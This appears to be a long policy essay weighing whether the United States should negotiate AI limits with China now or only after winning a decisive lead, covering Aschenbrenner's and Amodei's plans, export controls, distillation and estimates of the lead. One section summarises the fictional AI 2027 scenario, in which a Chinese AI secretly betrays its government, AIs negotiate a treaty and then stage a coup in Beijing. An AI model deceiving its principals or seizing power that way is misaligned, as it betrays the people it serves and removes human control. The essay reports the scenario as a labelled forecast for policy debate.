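# Winning a Decisive AI Lead Before Negotiating with China, or Opening Talks Now

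## Two answers to when the United States should negotiate with China on AI

The United States leads the world in artificial intelligence, and China is second. Officials in both countries worry that the most advanced systems could cause harm through accidents or misuse, and in September 2026 the two governments set up a formal dialogue on the subject. American officials and analysts disagree about when the United States should make China a serious offer. Some want the country to secure a commanding advantage before it offers anything ("lead first"), while others want it to negotiate before either side has such an advantage ("talk now").

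The United States could make China the same offer now or later. For example, each country could promise to hold back its most dangerous AI work and let the other check that it has done so. The American lead is now a matter of months. Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, put it at eight months shortly before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. In two years the lead may be far larger, or it may be gone.

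The date matters because it changes what each side gives up by agreeing. At eight months, Chinese leaders would give up a race they think they can still win. At two years, they would give up much less, but the Americans would give up a victory that looked close. If China had caught up in the meantime, the United States would have no lead to bargain with.

### The race and its vocabulary

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The Los Angeles Times, in *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026), named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most advanced companies and reported that they have begun to use their best models to train the next generation. Many researchers believe that the first company to master this process could gain a permanent lead. If they are right, an eight-month lead might be decisive. If progress stays gradual, a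 modest lead is worth less, because a follower eight months behind reaches the same capabilities eight months later.

Researchers reserve the word "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. But since September 2026 the administration of Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", has used "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said Xi had agreed to the new term. However, ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' announcements of their AI dialogue, and the Chinese one uses "AI" where the American one uses "SI". An "SI incident" in an American document may therefore involve only ordinary AI, such as a software agent that has broken into a website.

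US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, and remote access to them. They are the main American means of widening the gap. McGuire complains that Chinese firms can still buy some American chips, rent others through the cloud and smuggle more through third countries. Distillation narrows the gap. A company trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, copying part of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost, without needing to see how its makers built it.

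### Lead first

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, the best-known statement of this strategy, proposes that the United States offer China a deal once an American victory is clear. McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, has a more cautious version. He thinks the two countries cannot reach an effective agreement as long as Chinese leaders believe they can catch up and do not fear reprisal for cheating.

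McGuire sees three ways to change their minds. The United States could loosen its controls, let China catch up and hope for good faith. It could wait for an AI disaster to frighten Beijing, as the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 frightened Washington and Moscow into their first nuclear agreements. Or it could do what he recommends and tighten the controls until the gap is wide and growing. He expects that if China were far behind, it would welcome even modest limits on American AI and would keep its own promises because it would fear that superior American systems would detect any violation.

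He estimates that much tighter controls could stretch the lead to eighteen or twenty-four months. That may not be a decisive lead, meaning one large enough that the rival can neither catch up nor resist before the leader can impose terms. Aschenbrenner thinks two years would be enough, assuming AI progress becomes explosive. If progress is slower, two years might only be a comfortable head start.

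Waiting to negotiate until the United States has a decisive lead works only if it can both win that lead and keep it. That requires closing the gaps in export controls and stopping China from catching up through distillation and theft.

Chinese leaders must also recognise that they have lost. If only Americans believe in the lead, Beijing has no reason to bargain, and a government that is behind has good reasons to act as if it were not. Julian Gewirtz, a former China official in the Biden administration, gave an example in an interview that Schneider and Chow (2026) published as *Macartney to Mar-a-Lago*. Mao Zedong dismissed the atomic bomb as a paper tiger but was proud of the one China later built. Gewirtz reads the dismissal as posturing by a weaker country.

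A rival that does recognise the lead might also attack. Aschenbrenner hopes a generous offer would prevent a last-ditch attempt at sabotage. But he would make the offer only once victory is clear, and the temptation to attack is presumably greatest just before then.

Finally, the winner has to make a fair offer when nobody can force it to. Aschenbrenner would have the United States promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. Chinese leaders would have to believe in advance that an all-powerful United States would be so generous. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development if it leaves China in second place for good, and an offer from a decisive winner would more or less do that. McGuire would answer that a China stuck in second place is still better off with some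 rules than with none. He may be right if China has given up hope of catching up, but that is a lot to ask of a government that still thinks it can.

### Talk now

Advocates of early talks tend to doubt that the lead will ever grow large enough to have this effect. According to The Wire China's introduction to an interview with him, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby thinks that the chip controls have failed and that the two countries should strike a safety agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons. Others take no position on the controls. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) urged Trump to make an "AI deal" with China while granting that the two countries are competing fiercely and have logical reasons to do so. Scott Singer (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks that no year will ever be good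 for US–China AI diplomacy but that 2026 is much better than 2024.

This strategy also has demanding premises, most obviously that China is willing to bargain, which McGuire doubts. He recalls that when the two governments held their first AI dialogue in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls. Singer replies that much has changed since then. He points to Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute that now runs its own tests for extreme risks, and says a cofounder of Anthropic found the results similar to his company's. The Los Angeles Times adds that China's spy chief warned in September 2026 that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control, and that an American official considered this an accurate picture of private thinking in Beijing. These reports are decent evidence that Chinese officials take the danger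 seriously. They are weaker evidence that those officials would accept limits, because according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), they also suspect that "safety" is another name for holding China back.

Each side must also be able to verify that the other is keeping the agreement. McGuire thinks this is impossible for AI at present, and senior US officials share the doubt. RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) cites SALT, the US–Soviet arms talks that began in 1969, which required no trust, only a shared judgment that having no agreement was worse than having an imperfect one. The point about trust is fair, but it doesn't show that an AI agreement could be verified. Satellites could count the missile launchers that SALT dealt with, whereas an AI model is a file, and the chips that train it also do much harmless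 work.

The last premise is that the leader can hold talks without losing its advantage. McGuire believes that Beijing treats AI dialogues as a way to obtain technology, and the obvious worry is that the United States would trade "chips for safety", relaxing its controls in return for Chinese promises. Singer wants talks but rejects that trade in the same Carnegie Endowment article. Recent events suggest that a government can keep chip controls separate from talks, at least when the talks are modest. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres, and Trump still met Xi in Shenzhen three days later, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

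### What "talks" can mean

After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he and Xi agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) noted that China's record of the meeting gives little more detail. The phrase could cover a telephone line, a series of seminars or a treaty. Much of the argument over timing is just as vague, and people who seem to disagree are often thinking of different things.

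The most modest proposal is an incident channel, through which one government would quickly warn the other that something has gone wrong. The China analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Both governments would first need to require their own companies to report such events, and then to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had a more serious incident in mind, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to get into the habit of talking before they need to.

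A channel like this is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding between rivals without limiting what either can build. War on the Rocks (2026) traces the idea to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which the Americans used during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. Such measures are easy to agree on but also easy to abandon, as Russia showed in 2023 when it announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement of this type.

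A second possibility is an exchange in which specialists compare the risks they fear and how they test models before release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the American side, said in November 2026 that he expected one, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) would limit it to technical matters such as cybersecurity and the reliability of AI systems, with no negotiation and no discussion of export controls. The exchange would let each government see some of what the other is doing about safety. Without that, leaders "will understandably assume the worst" about the other side's recklessness, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment in a passage that Jewish World Review reprinted.

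Some people think the exchange could do harm. Drexel argues in *Promethean Rivalry* that the American emphasis on catastrophic risk is counterproductive, because it leaves China free to offer other nations a more optimistic vision of AI. Another drawback may be that a good test for dangerous abilities can reveal something about the models it was designed for. Neither objection has much to do with how far ahead the United States is, so neither is a reason to wait for a bigger lead.

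Under binding limits on development, each country would accept a ceiling on what it builds or agree to slow its frontier work, which people in the field call pacing. This is arms control in the ordinary sense, an agreement between rivals to restrict their own military power, and unlike a hotline, it needs verification. The Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), wanted the two governments to start discussing pacing in September. McGuire expects Beijing to resist, since Chinese strategists have long regarded arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages.

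Some promises fall in between. Bessent reported after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. That would restrict how the two militaries use AI, but not its development. The agreement is also oral, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the meeting includes it.

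Once these meanings are separated, several of the opponents hold similar positions. McGuire wants maximum pressure on China but accepts a dialogue limited to safety, which he has said could help build confidence. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, see plenty for the two countries to talk about but concede that neither is ready to slow down. Singer calls a grand bargain neither realistic nor desirable. Some people on Trump's team question negotiating with China at all, but the analysts' dispute over timing is mostly about binding limits and whether a larger American lead would make China more or less willing to accept them.

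### The precedent of 1945

The United States has faced a similar choice once before. From July 1945 to August 1949, it was the only country with atomic bombs. In the first months of that monopoly, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and Secretary of State James Byrnes disagreed over whether to approach the Soviet Union immediately or first use the American advantage in diplomacy. Historians now know what the United States gained from its lead.

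## The plan to win first and then offer a deal

Leopold Aschenbrenner used to work at OpenAI on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. On 4 June 2024, after leaving the company, he released *Situational Awareness*, the book-length essay that includes *The Free World Must Prevail*. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) pointed out that Aschenbrenner was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

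The plan depends on a forecast by Aschenbrenner (2024), who expected AI companies to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do the intellectual work of a skilled person, by about 2027. Hundreds of millions of copies would then take over AI research and fit a decade of progress into a year. He calls this the intelligence explosion and thinks it would lead to superintelligence by 2030. A country with a slight lead when it began could end up far ahead.

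### Securing the lead

Aschenbrenner starts with security. A finished AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. In the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he says he worries most about a theft just before the intelligence explosion. If China stole a model that could do AI research, it could start its own explosion at once, however far behind it had been.

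He thinks the laboratories' unpublished training methods need protection even sooner. They could help China as much as a computing cluster ten or more times larger, and an engineer could pass many of them on in a short conversation. In 2024 he warned that the most important ones would leak within two years. He would therefore disconnect the data centres from outside networks, guard them like military bases and have researchers work in secure rooms under constant monitoring. This would slow the laboratories down, but he would rather they work at 90% of their current pace and preserve the national advantage than let China steal everything. He also cites a security expert who estimated that China could probably still steal the weights from companies that protected them on their own, if it made this its top priority, so he wants the government to take charge of security.

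The plan also requires the computing clusters to be in the United States. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner objects to American companies building them in "dictatorships that offer easy money". He expects the largest clusters to need about 100 gigawatts of power, and notes that China added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. On these figures, China could make up for worse chips by building more.

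Another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, *IV. The Project*, predicts that the government will take charge by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner would bring in Britain for its researchers at Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their chipmaking, and other democracies for their industry. His model for this alliance is the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb and not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent.

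All of this is supposed to produce what he calls a "healthy lead" of about two years. He values the lead in large part because the United States could use some of it to work on safety. He imagines American researchers stopping for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion because they no longer trust their safety tests, or moving a large share of their computing power from making AI more capable to making it controllable. A country with a lead of only two months would fall behind if it did either.

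A six-month pause would cut a two-year lead to eighteen months, which Aschenbrenner would presumably accept. But it would cut the eight-month lead that McGuire estimated in 2026 to two months, which is the neck-and-neck race Aschenbrenner most wants to avoid. His plan therefore needs a much larger lead than the United States has, and some of the measures that protect that lead would also slow the country down.

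### Turning a technical lead into a military one

Aschenbrenner compares the effect of such a lead to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, but had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The ground war lasted 100 hours. According to *Situational Awareness*, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

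He puts the coalition's technological advantage at twenty to thirty years, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each year would then bring at least ten years' worth of progress, so a lead of two or three years would give a country about the same advantage as the coalition had.

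However, the coalition had spent years buying its weapons and training people to use them. Even if an AI could design a better missile in an afternoon, a country would still need a factory to build it and a range to test it. Aschenbrenner expects robots to solve the factory problem, and he thinks superhuman hacking could shut down an enemy's forces before any factory was ready. Hacking is the better answer, because software spreads as fast as a network can carry it. But an army can disconnect its most important systems if it expects to be hacked.

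The larger difference is that Iraq had no nuclear weapons and China has several hundred. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could defeat these weapons too. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers. Millions of drones the size of mice could slip into a country and sabotage its nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that survived. As a small example of what is already possible, he cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies stopped 99% of about 300 missiles and drones.

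The Iranian weapons carried conventional explosives. If China launched 500 nuclear warheads, a 99% success rate would let five through. Aschenbrenner would reply that American drones would have destroyed most of the warheads on the ground. They might, but an American president would be risking several cities on a system that had never fought a nuclear war. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, leaves open whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance.

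### The terms of the offer

Aschenbrenner would have the United States offer China and other adversaries noninterference, a share of the peaceful benefits, and a promise never to use superintelligence against them offensively. In return, according to the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on the government project, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make commitments about the safe use of AI, and accept restrictions on applications with both civilian and military uses.

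He thinks China would accept because its leaders would know they could not win and would have no other option. That depends on the nuclear claim, because if China's nuclear weapons still worked, its leaders could refuse the deal and keep building AI. The United States could not stop them by force without risking a nuclear war. It could still try to slow them down by sabotage or by cutting off their chips, but it does not need a decisive lead to do that.

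If superintelligence could disarm China, it is unclear why the United States would offer anything. Aschenbrenner answers that the United States would want to avoid a feverish standoff or a last-ditch attack on its own AI projects. That is a good reason to be generous to a country that has fallen far behind but can still do serious damage, but a much weaker one if that country has lost its deterrent. So the offer makes most sense if China is still dangerous, but then China could also hold out for better terms.

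### What produced the nonproliferation regime

Aschenbrenner cites nuclear weapons as evidence that a leading country can make this kind of bargain. He says the United States used its lead to offer other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for an international nonproliferation regime, ultimately backed by American military power. He calls this "the only path that's been shown to work" in *Situational Awareness*.

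The dates don't fit this account very well. During its atomic monopoly, the United States reached no agreement with the Soviet Union about the bomb. President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology, under the name Atoms for Peace, in a 1953 speech to the United Nations (Nephew and Bowen, 2025, *Updating the 'Atoms for Peace' bargain for the new nuclear age*). That was four years after the first Soviet test. The International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957, with the Soviet Union as a founding member. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most of the world's countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, opened for signature in 1968, after American and Soviet negotiators submitted identical drafts.

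The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, before their arsenals were equal. The United States still had about three times as many warheads, but Soviet missiles could already destroy American cities, and neither government could dictate terms to the other. They agreed because both wanted to keep the number of nuclear powers small, and the Soviet Union was especially keen to keep the bomb away from West Germany. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, describes superpower cooperation on nonproliferation as a catalyst for global nuclear security.

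American power did help to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could go without them partly because the United States had promised to defend both countries, and in the 1970s American pressure helped to end weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. All four governments depended on Washington for their security, and those that did not were harder to influence. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and stayed out of the NPT until 1992. India and Pakistan never joined, and both held nuclear tests in 1998, when the United States was more powerful relative to every other country than it had been for decades.

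The NPT also differs from Aschenbrenner's proposal in what it required of the main rival. It let the Soviet Union keep its bombs and required most other countries to go without. An equivalent agreement on AI would let both the United States and China have superintelligence while they kept it from everyone else, but Aschenbrenner wants China to give it up. The closest American precedent is the 1946 U.S. plan for international control of atomic energy, which would have prevented the Soviet Union from building a bomb. The Soviet Union rejected it. China might respond differently, because Soviet leaders in 1946 knew they could catch up, and Aschenbrenner is imagining a China that can't.

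He also concedes in a footnote that the arms cuts of the 1980s were stable because each superpower still had thousands of nuclear weapons, and neither could have gained much from a crash programme to build more. He mentions this to show why an AI treaty would be fragile, since a few months of secret work might be enough for breakout. But it also means that the most successful arms control of the Cold War depended on both sides being able to destroy each other, a situation his plan is meant to end.

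### Amodei's entente and the deal in *AI 2027*

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a gentler version of the plan in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". A coalition of democracies, which he calls an entente, would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI by securing its supply of chips, developing AI quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority while sharing the benefits of AI with more and more countries in exchange for their support. Eventually its worst adversaries would be so isolated that they would do better to take the same deal than to keep competing.

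Amodei does not say how many months or years ahead the democracies would need to be. He thinks even a temporary advantage might be enough, because the coalition could use it to gain a lasting one. The coalition would make its offer to friendly and undecided countries first, while the race was still on, and to China last, after China had seen what the others received. This order would let Chinese leaders check whether the coalition had kept its earlier promises. But a promise to a country whose support the coalition needs is easier to trust than one to a defeated rival.

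Amodei also asks for more in one respect, since he wants the countries that accept to support the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. The Chinese Communist Party would find that harder to accept than Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference, which would let it go on governing China. Amodei has since gone further. According to The Decoder, he recommended using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside" in an essay published in early 2026. *2028 AI leadership*, published by his company, Anthropic, counts the prospect of the Party leading in AI among the greatest threats to a successful transition to powerful AI.

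In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast with two endings. In the one where humanity survives, OpenBrain, a leading American company, loses its lead by rebuilding its AI to make it safer. By December 2027 it is level with its Chinese rival, DeepCent, but has five times as much computing power. Chinese leaders expect to fall hopelessly behind, so they want both countries to slow down and are considering war if the Americans refuse. Engineers on both sides have worked out how to verify an agreement, but neither government trusts the methods or wants to look weak, so they have not made a deal.

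By February 2028 the American AI is speeding up research 200-fold and the Chinese one 150-fold. The American AI presents the president with several strategies, including a compromise, and he chooses to race for a victory in which "we win, they lose". The deal comes only in July 2028, after both countries have built superhuman AI and begun to build robot armies, and the two AIs negotiate most of it. The Chinese AI secretly cares nothing for China and betrays it in return for a share of space resources. The treaty that the governments sign requires them to replace their AI chips with new ones that can run only an AI built to enforce the agreement. Both countries switch gradually and at the same pace, so that neither gains by backing out halfway. In 2030 the AIs organise a bloodless coup in Beijing.

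The lead in this story is months at most, far short of Aschenbrenner's two years, and the United States signs without waiting for a clear victory. China signs because its own AI has deceived it into thinking the treaty is fair, not because it has accepted defeat. So the story is not an example of a loser sensibly accepting a winner's offer, though it does show why the loser might regret accepting.

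Kokotajlo and his colleagues labelled the scenario a forecast, not a recommendation. They would prefer something close to the opposite. In the team's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree on verified limits before either has superintelligence, according to a post by Rodriguez and Cox on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### Provocation, control and trust

Some critics think Aschenbrenner's plan would help cause the race it describes. Kannegieter's *Against Aschenbrenner*, a forum post from July 2024, argues that governments which believe Aschenbrenner's story about national security will act in ways that make it come true. Kannegieter warns that leaders who think a contest is existential and will be over in a few years can justify almost anything, and he gives the Vietnam War as an example of where this has led. He also argued that AGI was much further away than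 Aschenbrenner claimed, but that objection has held up poorly. He cited a set of abstract puzzles on which the best AI system at the time scored 43%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has since verified scores of about 98%.

Aschenbrenner replies that China will race as soon as its leaders see how powerful AI is becoming, whatever Americans write. As of late 2026 this is at least partly right, since China has built a serious AI industry and did not need an American essay to prompt it. But how fast a government races and how many risks it takes can still change. A Chinese official who reads that Americans hope to be able to destroy China's nuclear forces has a good reason to want more missiles and fewer delays for safety testing.

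He might also want to act before it was too late. *Panda vs. Eagle* (2024), a newsletter post that argues for cooperation, predicts that China and Russia would probably take military action to prevent permanent American supremacy. In another footnote to *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner also worries about a limited window in which countries would have a strong incentive to disable an enemy's computing clusters, before the leader could turn its better AI into missile defences or swarms of drones. Much of that window will have passed by the time an American victory is clear enough for the offer Aschenbrenner proposes.

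If the leading country loses control of the AI it builds, there may be no winner. Aschenbrenner himself calls the reliable control of AI much smarter than people "an unsolved technical problem". Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that Amodei's strategy is against American security interests whatever one thinks of China. *Panda vs. Eagle* makes a similar point about Aschenbrenner's strategy. If racing might kill everyone, including all Americans, pursuing global limits may be better.

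Supporters of the plan reply that a lead gives a country time to be cautious. Aschenbrenner is surely right that two countries a few weeks apart would take more risks than a country with two years to spare. But the leader has to be willing to stop. In *AI 2027*, the American company builds a superintelligence without being sure that it is under control. Some people plead for more time, but the company moves on to even more capable designs because its Chinese rival is close behind. A two-year lead would weaken that excuse. Aschenbrenner admits, though, that American companies would also have to stop racing one another, which is one reason he wants a single government project.

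Two years might also be too short, though nobody knows how long the safety research will take. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen, who supports a verified slowdown by the United States and China and would spread the development of superintelligence over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so". If he is right, no plausible American lead would be enough, and the United States would need China's agreement before the dangerous work began. If six months of extra research is enough, Aschenbrenner's plan looks much better.

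Finally, the plan requires Chinese leaders to trust a government that they could no longer punish for breaking its word. Scholars of bargaining call this a commitment problem. Aschenbrenner says that allies in the project would provide checks and balances on America's use of superintelligence, and that he would rather trust a constitutional democracy with this power than any dictator. Many Americans would agree with him, but Chinese leaders are the ones who would have to accept the deal.

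The Quebec Agreement is an awkward model for that purpose. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets. Most members did not know the agreement existed. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had built a hydrogen bomb. If a close ally did better by having its own weapon than by relying on an American promise, Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that they would too.

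Chinese leaders can read Aschenbrenner's essay now, while they still have time to avoid losing, and they will try harder to avoid it the less they trust the promise. This is so even if, as Aschenbrenner could answer, a China that had already lost would have to accept the promise because it would have nothing better.

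## How large the American lead is and what would widen or shrink it

Aschenbrenner's plan needs an American lead of about two years. Most estimates from 2026 put the actual lead at between four and nine months, depending on what the estimators measured and how.

### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures the gap on a given day by how long ago an American model first beat the score of the best Chinese model available that day. On this measure, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months.

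In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is a reasonable guide to the American lead over China. However, the average difference in score was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The two estimates differ because progress is uneven. The best American score hardly moved between August and mid-November 2025, then rose by almost five points in a month.

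Chinese progress is uneven too. By Epoch AI's September scores, the American lead was seven months on 15 July 2026. The next day Moonshot, a Beijing company, released its Kimi K3 model, and the lead fell to a little over four months. An estimate made the week after a big Chinese release can therefore show a much smaller American lead than one made the week before it.

In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, put two Chinese models level in hacking ability with closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. McGuire told CFR that a joint British and American assessment put Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities. But a gap measured in months can miss tasks that only the leading model can do. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3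 trailed by a wide margin at exploiting known flaws in the Chrome browser and could not manage the hardest levels at all.

In December 2026 an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimated that China was six to seven months behind the United States. The article relies mainly on Epoch, which dates models by their public release. Its author would add two months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often delay releasing their best models, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

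All these estimates measure how long ago American companies reached the level that Chinese companies have reached now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that the time China will need to reach today's American level is a different quantity and harder to estimate. The lead-first plan depends on this second number, which could be much larger than six months if China lost its supply of chips, or close to zero if China stole a model.

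### Two years on the same scale

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on Epoch's scale, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by 14 or 15 points a year since September 2024.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scored 167. Kimi K3, the best Chinese model at the time, scored 157, which put it ten points, or about eight months at the usual rate of improvement, behind. For the United States to have a two-year lead, the gap would have to triple to about 31 points. The best Chinese model would then have been roughly as capable as o1-preview, which OpenAI released two years before Astra and which scored about 136. It was one of the first models to reason through a problem before answering.

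A six-month gap equals seven points or slightly more in Epoch's scores, roughly the difference between GPT-5.2 Pro, the best model of December 2025, and Claude Fable 5, the best of June 2026. A user would notice the improvement, but nobody has shown that a difference of this size would decide a military contest. The scores are also imprecise. The margin of error for Kimi K3 is five points wide, which is more than four months of progress.

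### How a follower keeps up

Based on computing power alone, China should be further behind than it is. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* gives rough figures for October 2026, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. China had about a million in its own chips and could reach almost another million through data centres abroad, while the United States had more than thirty million.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, compared leading American and Chinese companies and found that the American ones had about sixteen times as much computing power. It calculated that this advantage should produce a lead of about thirteen months, based on how capabilities have grown with computing power. It then estimated that distillation shortens the lead by about six and a half months. ChinaTalk builds on this work and concludes that China would be thirteen to fourteen months behind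 if it could not follow American companies closely. It compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding in the leader's slipstream.

Distillation is the best-documented way of doing this. The think tank CNAS (2026) explains that a company can target the skills it wants to copy by choosing its questions. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Anthropic had caught three Chinese companies using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. By September, Anthropic had counted close to 200 million suspicious exchanges. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3 and credits changes to the model's design.

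A follower also saves money by knowing what works. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite having little public information. Several companies also built reasoning models after OpenAI had shown that the method worked. Ideas also spread through blog posts, gossip and spies. According to ChinaTalk, American companies pay a premium for new datasets and practice environments that sellers offer more widely, and far more cheaply, a few months later.

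Chinese companies train many of their models on American chips. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an IFP estimate that China gets nearly a quarter of its computing power by renting it abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips.

China's strengths in talent, electricity and data probably matter less than Americans fear. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, and that companies in both countries train on much the same, mostly Western, internet. Aschenbrenner worried that China could use its abundant electricity to make up for worse chips, but Qian answers that China has too few chips, not just worse ones. That shortage could ease, because China has been importing about 90 advanced chipmaking machines a year. *The Lithography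 Lever* warns that at this rate it could approach the American level of AI chip production within a decade.

Critics of the chip controls think scarcity has made Chinese companies better at using the chips they have. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* says the controls have encouraged Chinese workarounds and new model designs. Chinese companies have found clever ways to save computing power, but American companies can copy those methods and run many more experiments of their own.

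Even if the United States could stop all the copying, its lead would be about ten months short of two years on ChinaTalk's estimate. On IFP's figures, a sixteenfold advantage in computing power produces a thirteen-month lead, so each of the four doublings adds a little over three months. At that rate, a two-year lead would take more than seven doublings, or an advantage of about 170 to 1. This is only a rough extrapolation, and other estimates are more generous. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. If so, the United States might already have enough chips for a two-year lead, provided that China could copy nothing.

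### What a slowdown would cost

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead" and that every month therefore counted, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Amodei wants to slow down, but in a September 2026 essay that Qian quotes, he warned that Chinese projects would pull ahead if the democracies slowed by more than their lead. Both men assume that China would keep up its present speed. ChinaTalk argues that China would slow down too, because a follower has less to copy when the leader slows.

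In the first approach, the government limits what companies can put into AI development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a sizable part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a company that gives up half its chips loses much less than half its progress. It would lose a little over three months of progress, based on IFP's figures.

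Losing three months would still erase about half of the present lead, although China would also have fewer American advances to copy. The loss would grow if the limit stayed in place while China kept adding chips, since each doubling of its chips would cut the lead by about another three months. A chip shortage would slow this but not stop it. ChinaTalk's conclusion is therefore more convincing for a short slowdown than for an indefinite one.

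In the second scenario, companies keep building at full speed but test their models for longer before releasing them. Suppose copying American models saves China six months. If American companies hold back each model for an extra six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk says the true gap would probably hold steady and might widen.

This argument depends on how much China learns from publicly sold models. Delaying a release would not prevent a spy from stealing the model or a researcher from describing it to a friend. IFP's estimate for distillation also rests on limited evidence, including experiments with DeepSeek's R1, which came out in January 2025. If distillation now gains China two months instead of six, a long delay would deprive it of much less.

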